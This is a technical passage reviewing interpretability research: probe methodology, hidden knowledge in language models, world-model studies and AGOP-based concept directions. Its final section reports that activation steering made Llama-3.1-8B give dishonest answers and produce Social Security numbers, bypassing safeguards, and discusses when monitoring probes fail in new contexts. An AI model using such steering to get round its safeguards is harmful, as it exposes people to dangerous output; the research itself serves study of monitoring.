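Billa's second measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively occupies. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values, so it equals k if the states spread evenly over k directions. In all the models, RankMe fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered. For the three hard tasks at the middle level (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), RankMe reached its minimum before the model learned the task, at every model size.

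This order depends on how one defines when a task is learned. The log-probability of the correct answer made half of its total improvement 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. If a task counts as learned at that halfway point, RankMe reached its minimum first in all the hard cases for the smallest model, but in only 22% of them for the model with 85 million parameters. Billa prefers the accuracy definition because accuracy is usually between 0% and 15% at the halfway point. That definition is reasonable for judging when a model becomes useful, but the log-probability results show that the outputs of the larger models were often improving before the change in geometry that is supposed to come first.

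The longest gap comes from Pythia-2.8B, a public language model with 2.8 billion parameters and saved training checkpoints. Billa looked for a task that this model learned late and found logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several items. RankMe on these prompts fell to 7.8 at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still 0% at step 10,000, then reached 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000. Billa puts the gap at about 49,000 steps, which matches the time from the recovery to the 24% checkpoint.

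This recovery is hard to treat as an early sign of logical deduction, because RankMe also reached its minimum within the first 256 steps on seven other benchmarks. Any task that the model learned late would therefore show a long gap. In the smaller Pythia-410M, RankMe fell similarly on the logical-deduction prompts, to 6.8, but accuracy peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%. Billa did not run probes on Pythia, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states contained the answers during those 49,000 steps. The link between the general change in the representation and the later ability is unclear.

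### Networks trained on wrong labels

Image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels offer a clearer case of good features with a poor readout. Their accuracy on correctly labelled test images usually rises at first, then falls as they memorize the wrong labels. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained fully connected and convolutional networks with 20% to 80% of the labels redrawn at random, and followed both the networks and several probes through training.

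The probes used the same wrong labels as the networks. One of them represents each class by a single vector, the main direction of the hidden states that carry that label, and assigns a new image to the class whose vector gives the largest projection. This can work even when most labels are wrong. Suppose there are ten classes and 80% of the labels are random. The images labelled "cat" are then 28% cats and 8% each of the other nine classes. If μ_k is the average hidden state of true class k, the average for the label "cat" is

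0.2·μ_cat + 0.08·Σ μ_k.

The sum is the same for every label, so the difference between two labels' averages still points in the right direction. Real networks can deviate from this because training can move a mislabelled image towards its wrong class.

In most of the networks, probe accuracy rose together with network accuracy and peaked at about the same time. The networks then got much worse, while the best probes usually declined less. The useful structure therefore appeared along with good predictions and lasted longer than they did, whereas in some accounts of grokking it appears before them.

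Ketha and Ramaswamy then replaced the network's last-layer weights with the probe's class vectors and set the biases to zero, so that the network made the same predictions as the probe. In most cases its test accuracy rose immediately, without further training or clean labels. Because only the readout changed, this is direct evidence that the representation held information the original readout did not use. A logistic regression probe, fitted to minimise its loss on the wrong labels, generally did worse than the class vectors when many labels were wrong. Both probes are linear, so the difference comes from how they are fitted. When they made the swap at epoch 40 and then continued ordinary training, much of the improvement often disappeared.

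ResNet-18 was the main exception. None of the probes on its later layers beat the network, and replacing the last layer often made the network worse. A nonlinear probe on its early layers did beat the network, but at high noise levels it already did so before training began. In that case the probe was using random features with 16,384 dimensions, so its accuracy is little evidence of what the network learned.

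Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson had already tried repairing only the readout in 2022. They studied classifiers that relied on misleading cues, such as the background in photographs of birds. They kept the features and retrained the last layer on a small set of images in which the background no longer predicted the kind of bird. Accuracy improved greatly on the photographs where the background had been misleading, so the features already distinguished the birds well enough. With this method, the new readout is trained to ignore the misleading features using extra data that lack the misleading correlation. Ketha and Ramaswamy's swap needs only the original training set, so it shows that the network's existing data were enough to find a better readout.

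### Factual knowledge that a model does not produce

Researchers often ask whether a language model stores facts that it fails to state. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's knowledge of a fact by scoring possible answers, pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one, and computing the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The paper calls a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities and internal if it also uses the hidden states.

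One question in the study asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates include two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, several of them involving BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the probability that the model generates them ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs. Scoring them by the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether an answer is correct does so in five, and a linear probe on the hidden states does so in all eight.

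The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

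This is a gap between stored and expressed knowledge, as Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge. Its practical value was limited because the models' sampled answers did not always include a correct one. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the missing correct answers had been added to the samples.

The probe has one advantage in this comparison because it learned from 2,000 questions of the same four types as the test questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, while the external scores had no such training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the training and test sets separate, so the probe could not simply have memorized the test answers. But it could still have learned how correct answers to these types of question tend to be represented in the hidden states.

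*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether such probes use information specific to the model. It compares a probe on a model's own hidden states with one on another model's states, both predicting whether the first model's answer is correct. On factual questions where the models disagree, the probe on the model's own states has an advantage of about 5%. A random sample of questions is not enough to establish this advantage. Much of the information that correctness probes use is therefore probably available to any capable model that reads the same text. Training the *Inside-Out* probe on another model's states would show how much this affects the 40% figure.

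Researchers also disagree about what these probes detect. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. Recalled answers are often true for well-known facts, but a model can also recall a familiar association that gives the wrong answer.

### How much is already in the output scores

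Some apparently hidden answers are visible in the model's output probabilities. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, counted how often the correct answer appeared among the model's k highest-scoring tokens. For Llama-3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the share rose from 17.2% for the top token to 57.9% for the top five. However, a token counted as a match if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer, so many matches could be fragments of other words.

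A second experiment gives firmer evidence. Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for "unsure", a reply the prompts had allowed. Accuracy on questions about popular topics rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B and from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B. The gap here is between the output scores and the answer the model gives, so blocking tokens can close part of it without access to hidden states.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli make this argument more generally. They asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, using 600 valid conclusions and 600 altered ones. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. Yet a linear probe could separate valid from invalid conclusions very well.

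Villuri and colleagues then looked at the margin, the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was positive for every conclusion, valid or invalid, and averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer changes. Replacing zero with a threshold fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy to 81%. The table shows accuracy when the models had to choose between YES and NO. AUC is the probability that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

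| Model size | Accuracy | Accuracy with a fitted threshold | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4 billion | 92.3% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8 billion | 94.3% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

For the smallest model, most of the loss occurs at the last step, when the margin is converted into an answer. Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the average margin close to zero and raised accuracy to about 81%, but largely preserved the order of the margins. The probe's remaining advantage over the margin was small and shrank from 0.076 to 0.008 as the models grew.

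The probe's score also overstates how well it detects logical validity. Without the premises, a probe still separated valid from altered conclusions with an AUC of 0.817, because many alterations made the sentence less plausible. When the altered conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. Those cases are much better evidence that the model had compared the conclusion with the premises.

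This critique doesn't apply directly to *Inside-Out*. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all the scores would not change the ranking, and a badly placed threshold cannot explain their gap. The tasks also differ, since Villuri and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt, while factual questions require recall. But the critique does suggest that the difference between the scores for "True" and "False" might rank answers better than the probability of "True", which Gekhman and colleagues used as an external score. Until someone tests this, the 40% figure is best read as the gap between a trained probe and three particular output scores.

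### Memorized pairs and new nouns

A probe can also be almost perfect on facts from training while the model does no better than chance on new cases. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, studied this with invented words. Children learn that balls are round, and also learn the more general rule that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Cacioli trained transformers with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters on sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". In the main condition, each of 32 nouns always appeared with one particular shape word ("mundi" for "blicket"), while the words for colour and texture varied.

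The models always chose the correct one of two shape words for a trained noun. A linear probe on the largest models' hidden states identified the correct one of ten shapes 99.2% of the time. For new nouns, the models chose correctly between two shape words only 50% to 52% of the time. Cacioli concludes that the models had memorized the pairs without learning the general rule.

However, the test for new nouns can't support that conclusion. Someone who had learned the rule would expect a new noun to have one fixed shape but couldn't know which one, so no learner could expect an accuracy above 50%.

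In a more informative follow-up test, Cacioli first gave the model a sentence that stated a new noun's shape, then asked about the noun. The average rank of the correct shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. It improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun, so the model was probably repeating a recent word. But this test also has a problem, because the model could barely distinguish the new nouns and so could hardly apply a shape to one and not another. The new nouns never appeared in training, so their embeddings were never adjusted, and their hidden states were almost identical. When Cacioli substituted the embeddings of trained nouns, the hidden states became as distinct as those of trained nouns.

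The study is therefore weak evidence that transformers can't learn such rules. It does show that a high probe score can be poor evidence of general structure. The 99.2% applies only to nouns the transformer was trained on, and the probe's own training data included examples of those nouns. In a control condition, which feature stayed fixed differed from noun to noun, so there was no general rule about shape to learn, but the probe still reached about 87%.

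The same models also stored information that their top predictions did not show. In four of the five training runs examined, the correct shape was never the model's most likely next word, even for trained nouns. The model usually predicted a shape word in the right position, but the wrong one for the noun. Yet it chose the correct word over a single alternative every time. How well the model seems to have learned a trained pair therefore depends on whether the test involves recognising the answer or producing it.

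### Does fine-tuning stay near the kernel regime?

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a new task. In the kernel regime, it would behave like regression with the pretrained model's neural tangent kernel. Pretraining has already shaped the model's features, so the fine-tuned model can benefit from them even if it learns no new ones during fine-tuning.

*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if a pretrained transformer is wide enough. The evidence from real models is mixed. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) cites earlier experiments that support the linear approximation for pretrained language models. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) reports that one of the main earlier studies, by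 Malladi and colleagues, found that kernel behaviour does not always appear and that a meaningful prompt, which presents the new task in a form suited to the pretrained model, was critical.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to push fine-tuning towards the kernel regime by penalising movement away from the pretrained weights. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. They compared the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of its linear approximation. The table gives some of their results for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

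| Penalty strength | Distance the parameters moved | Difference from the linear model's predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 2.791 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.589 | 3.397 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 3.331 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 2.303 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 1.712 | 89.3% |

A strong penalty brought the two models closer together, but a weak one made them differ more than no penalty did, even though the parameters moved less. The strongest penalty also lowered accuracy, and on a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, it reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. The differences between the models are hard to interpret without knowing how much fine-tuning changed the predictions overall, because a difference of 2.8 could be a large or small part of that change.

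The results show that a penalty can make fine-tuning more kernel-like, but not that ordinary fine-tuning is already in the kernel regime. Whether ordinary fine-tuning is in that regime probably depends on the task, the prompt and how far training moves the weights. A small model trained to classify reviews is also a limited guide to the long training runs that turn a large language model into an assistant or agent, which give the features more opportunity to change.

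## From decodable structure to what a model has acquired

When an analyst finds the structure of a task inside a model that still has a high test error, it is tempting to conclude that the model has already learned part of the task. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. An analyst can recover the structure from the trained model.
2. The same tool does not recover it from the raw inputs or from an untrained model.
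3. The model's outputs depend on the structure.
4. A little further training, or a new readout, turns the structure into accuracy.

A high probe score supports only the first premise, and the others can fail separately. For example, a network might compute x1·x2 in one hidden unit but give that unit an output weight of zero. A probe could then read the product perfectly, and a new readout could use it, but the network's own outputs would not depend on it.

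### When the probe learns the task itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task from almost any representation that keeps the inputs distinct, so its accuracy may reflect its own learning. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which measure what is there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

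Their remedy is a control task that the probe can learn only by memorizing. If the real task is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, the control task assigns each distinct word a random label and uses it every time the word occurs. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, while another scores 96% and 70%. The second probe is slightly less accurate on the real task but is better evidence about the representation, because its selectivity is 26 points rather than 5.

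In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes of similar accuracy. Multilayer probes were more accurate at predicting the grammatical links between words. Redesigning multilayer probes could make them more selective with a small loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, often did not make them more selective.

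Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random word labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure relies on the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels, but each random label depends only on the word, so a representation that clearly identifies the word makes the label easy to learn. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the accuracy comes from the probe or the representation, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets it the same way.

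A control is most useful when it tests for a shortcut that the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies the effect of copying hidden states from a model's written reasoning into another run of the model. Only some of the copied states recover the correct answer, and the probes predict which ones will. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position a state came from. The experimenters therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

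None of this affects the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which is computed from a fitted predictor using a formula with no trainable parameters and so can't learn the task itself.

### What the data and an untrained network already contain

To show that training made a property easier to decode, a probe on the trained network has to outperform probes on both the raw inputs and an untrained network. The raw-input probe tests whether the property was easy to decode before any processing, and the untrained-network probe tests whether the architecture alone makes it easy to decode.

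This standard isn't too strict, even though everything a model learns from its data was already in the data, as long as every comparison uses the same probe. A linear probe explains none of the variance of x1·x2 from the raw coordinates, so if it explains all of it from a hidden layer, the layer has made the product usable to a linear readout. This is true even if a more powerful probe could find the product in the raw inputs.

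A linear probe can also read x1·x2 from a very wide layer of random features, if it has enough training examples. The trained and untrained networks then get the same score, so the comparison doesn't show what training contributed. The number of examples the probe needs does show it. In the earlier example with 200 coordinates, the probe needed two examples on the trained network and about 20,000 on the random one. Comparing probes at several training set sizes is therefore more informative than comparing them at one.

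### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

A probe can usually decode many descriptions of the same situation from a hidden state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that if a probe can predict several of them, its accuracy can't show which one the model uses. For example, earlier studies trained transformers on lists of moves from the board game Othello and probed them for the state of the board. The results depended on whether the probe labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was.

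In a causal test, researchers change the structure inside a running model and measure the effect on its outputs. They can delete the structure to test whether the model normally depends on it, as when Nanda and colleagues removed five frequencies from a network's outputs. They can also copy a hidden state from one run into another to test whether the structure is enough to change the answer.

Both kinds of test can mislead. If a network stores the same information twice, deleting either copy may have no effect. Deleting a direction can also remove other information encoded along it. Adding a large vector can push hidden states far outside their normal range, so a change in the output may show only what one can force the model to do. Experimenters can guard against this by comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length, and by copying in states that the model produced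 on other inputs.

In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) also warn about tests that replace part of a model with a simplified version and check that the loss stays the same. Any approximation that preserves the loss passes, even if it works differently from the original. Its features may then predict the model's behavior well without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

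### When retraining teaches instead of revealing

Almost any network becomes accurate with enough further training, so the fourth premise means little unless it limits how much is allowed. A sensible limit is the amount of training needed to reach the same accuracy from an untrained network or from the raw inputs. There is no natural boundary between training that reveals what a network has already learned and training that teaches it something new, but a readout that needs ten examples where the baseline needs ten million is clearly revealing what the network has learned.

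The source of the new labels matters as well as their number. When Ketha and Ramaswamy replaced the last layer of image classifiers, they used only the original, partly wrong training labels, so the new readout can't have learned from better data. Gekhman and colleagues used new labels for their probe of factual knowledge but took several steps to keep the test facts out of them. For questions about marriages, they also made sure nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, because a question and answer about one spouse also reveal whom the other married.

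They trained the probe mostly on questions that the language model could answer. For each of these, they paired the model's correct answer with a wrong one obtained by sampling more randomly. If the wrong answers had come mainly from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar topics, which doesn't help to choose between two answers to the same question. They did not test whether this happens.

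Halving the probe's training set from 2,000 questions to 1,000 made very little difference. This suggests the probe learned a general sign of correctness instead of accumulating facts.

### Three cases

The table applies the four premises to three models from earlier sections. The kernel fit is the worked example with 100 dimensions, 1,000 examples and one relevant direction. The recursive feature machine (RFM) is halfway through its plateau in learning modular addition.

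| Premise | Fixed-kernel fit | RFM in mid-plateau | Language model with unstated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst can recover the structure | yes, from the AGOP | partly, by looking for circulant blocks | yes, with a trained probe |
| Baselines lack it | no, linear regression on the same data also finds it | yes, the starting matrix has no links between the two numbers | partly, since other models' states contain much of the same information |
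| Outputs depend on it | yes | yes, because the kernel uses the matrix | unknown |
| It is cheap to turn into accuracy | yes, with a refit in one variable | not with a new readout, but with a few more iterations | only to a small extent |

The kernel fit depends heavily on the direction it reveals. Projecting the inputs onto that direction and refitting cuts the error by more than half, while the same refit along a random direction would predict almost nothing. But the kernel's features are the same as before training, and the analyst has to do the projection. Zhu and colleagues describe the gradients as containing enough information for "post-hoc representation recovery, without weight evolution". That is more accurate than saying the model has learned a representation.

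The RFM is almost the reverse. Its features change during the plateau, but they are not yet good enough for accurate predictions. At every iteration, the algorithm uses the current feature matrix to fit a new kernel predictor to all the training data, so its test accuracy already shows what a new readout of this kind can achieve. That accuracy stays near zero for about eight iterations, so the features at that stage don't support accurate predictions, at least with a readout of this type. A few more iterations make the predictions accurate without new examples, by improving the features. Further iterations don't guarantee this result. In the runs on symmetric training sets, structure formed but test accuracy stayed at 0%.

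The language model is the hardest case to judge. A probe on its hidden states ranks correct answers above wrong ones better than the model's output scores do, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether changing the hidden states would change the answers, so we don't know whether the model uses this information when it answers. Using the probe to choose among the model's answers raised accuracy only slightly. It would be safer to say that the model's states distinguish correct answers from wrong ones than that the model knows the answers.

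In all three cases the test score understates what an analyst can get from the model.

### Accurate predictions without the expected structure

Conversely, predictions can be accurate without knowledge of the law that explains them. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits, without the law of gravity that Isaac Newton later used to explain those shapes. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer is more like Kepler or Newton. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

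To find out what the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on small new datasets and studied how it generalized. They created 100 datasets whose labels were simple functions of a planetary system's state, which in Newtonian mechanics consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that had organized its knowledge around the state should give similar answers for similar states. Instead, the fine-tuned models often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

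They also fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the gravitational force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19·m1)), where m1 is one of the masses. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true state as input.

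That comparison is somewhat unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass. A transformer that is given only positions therefore can't infer the force on an unfamiliar planet, even if it has learned the law of gravity. This could explain a formula that lacks the planet's mass, but not one that lacks the distance.

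Experiments on Othello gave a clearer idea of what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models on random labels for board positions and measured whether they responded similarly to different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one 0.708. Pretraining raised this score for the four other architectures they tested. But a second score, for telling different boards apart, fell after pretraining for all five architectures.

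The models seem to group together boards with the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right. Predicting legal moves is close to what the pretraining task required, so the models had learned as much of the board as they needed. An analyst may expect more structure than the task requires.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed largely because of how its input data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as those for distant ones. In the trained model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points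 in the model's representation, which makes it hard to compute distances and the forces that depend on them.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, with noise in the past positions so that the models learned to correct small errors. They varied how many past positions each model could attend to, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse.

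| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The models with a short history resembled Newton's mechanics, while those with a long history resembled Kepler's method of describing the orbit as an ellipse. The long-history models predicted more accurately because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise, but they had less of the structure that physicists regard as fundamental.

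The result for the short history is less surprising than it looks. For a small time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A model that predicts well from two positions has to compute something close to the acceleration. In this dataset the sun always has the same mass, so the acceleration is also the force per unit of planetary mass. The probes confirm that the force is present, but they don't show whether a model would rely on it in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues asked. Testing that would require fine-tuning the two-position model on small datasets in the same way.

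The dispute shows how much a negative result depends on which structure the analyst looked for. Probing the long-history model only for forces would have suggested that it represented orbits only moderately well, although it encoded them almost perfectly in other terms.

### Explaining a prediction by its training examples

Interpretability researchers usually try to explain a model in terms of the features it has learned. In the kernel regime a model learns no features, so researchers have to explain what training did in terms of the training examples.

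Kernel ridge regression makes this exact. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

f(x) = Σ sᵢ(x)·yᵢ, with s(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x),

and the weights sᵢ(x) don't depend on the labels. If someone changes the label of example i by 1, the prediction at x changes by exactly sᵢ(x).

These weights differ from the similarities. Suppose two training inputs each have similarity 1 to themselves and 0.5 to each other, and a new input has similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.4 to the second. With no ridge penalty, the prediction is 0.8·y1 + 0·y2. The second example has no influence even though it resembles the new input, because the first example already accounts for that resemblance.

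When a network learns features, changing a label also changes the kernel, and this formula no longer holds. Influence functions estimate the effect of a training example on a prediction in such networks. The usual version needs the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which takes a great deal of computation for large models. Greenspan and colleagues point to a recent Bayesian version that does not need this matrix.

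The AGOP is useful in both regimes, but in the kernel regime its leading directions show what the predictions are most sensitive to, not what the model has learned to represent.

### Concept directions for monitoring and steering

In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use the AGOP to find directions in a language model's hidden states that correspond to concepts such as harmful content or a made-up answer. They start with prompts labeled 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. For each layer, they train an RFM to predict the label from the hidden state of the last token. The leading eigenvectors of its AGOP are the concept directions for that layer. To detect the concept in new text, they project the hidden states onto these directions and train a final classifier on the projections from all the layers.

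The table shows accuracy at detecting hallucinations, or made-up content, from the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The last row is for GPT-4o, a larger model prompted to judge the text. HaluEval and FAVA contain text with and without hallucinations, while HaluEval-Wild contains six categories of questions that tend to cause them.

| Detector | HaluEval, question answering | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
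| RFM in every layer and for the final classifier | 93.8% | 68.4% | 64.5% |
| Logistic regression in both roles | 93.5% | 61.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 66.9% | 46.2% |

The large gap on HaluEval is weak evidence about the AGOP, since logistic regression did almost as well. Both detectors were trained on thousands of labelled examples from the benchmark, so they may have learned its particular style of false answer. The GPT-4o figure is also uncertain. Beaglehole and colleagues list identical GPT-4o results for two HaluEval tasks, although the unmodified Llama model scored 60.0% on one and 76.8% on the other, so one of the GPT-4o entries may be a mistake. On FAVA and HaluEval-Wild, the differences between the RFM and the best alternative in the table are within the reported uncertainty.

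The RFM had a clearer advantage when the task changed. Beaglehole and colleagues used directions learned from question answering to detect hallucinations in general text. With the single best layer, the RFM reached 82.0%, linear regression 78.6% and logistic regression 71.0%. The gap narrowed when they combined all the layers, and the detectors in the table scored 83.7% and 81.8%.

To steer a model, the method adds a multiple of the concept direction to the hidden state of every token in every layer. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough to find a direction. Examples include making Llama-3.1-8B write in Shakespearean English, give dishonest answers, or do both at once. Combining the directions for harmful content and Shakespearean English made the model produce US Social Security numbers in that style, so anyone with access to a model's hidden states could use the method to get around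 its safeguards.

Steering provides causal evidence that a detector's accuracy can't, because it shows that moving along the direction is enough to change what the model writes. But showing that the model relies on that direction without steering would require deleting the direction and measuring what the model can no longer do.

A monitor also has to work in contexts that its training examples did not cover. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the error of a linear probe that learns a concept in one context and is then applied in another:

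error ≈ Φ(−s·α).

Here Φ is again the standard normal distribution function, s measures how well the two classes are separated in the new context, and α is the cosine of the angle between the concept's directions in the two contexts. The formula assumes that the classifier's threshold suits the new context. If s is 2, the error is about 2% when the directions coincide, 16% when α is 0.5, and 50% when they are perpendicular.

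In their theory, the directions are better aligned in deeper networks, but the nonlinearity after each layer weakens the alignment. They found the same weakening in the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, and removing the nonlinearity made linear probes transfer better. A monitor may therefore work better in new contexts if it reads a layer's values before the nonlinearity.
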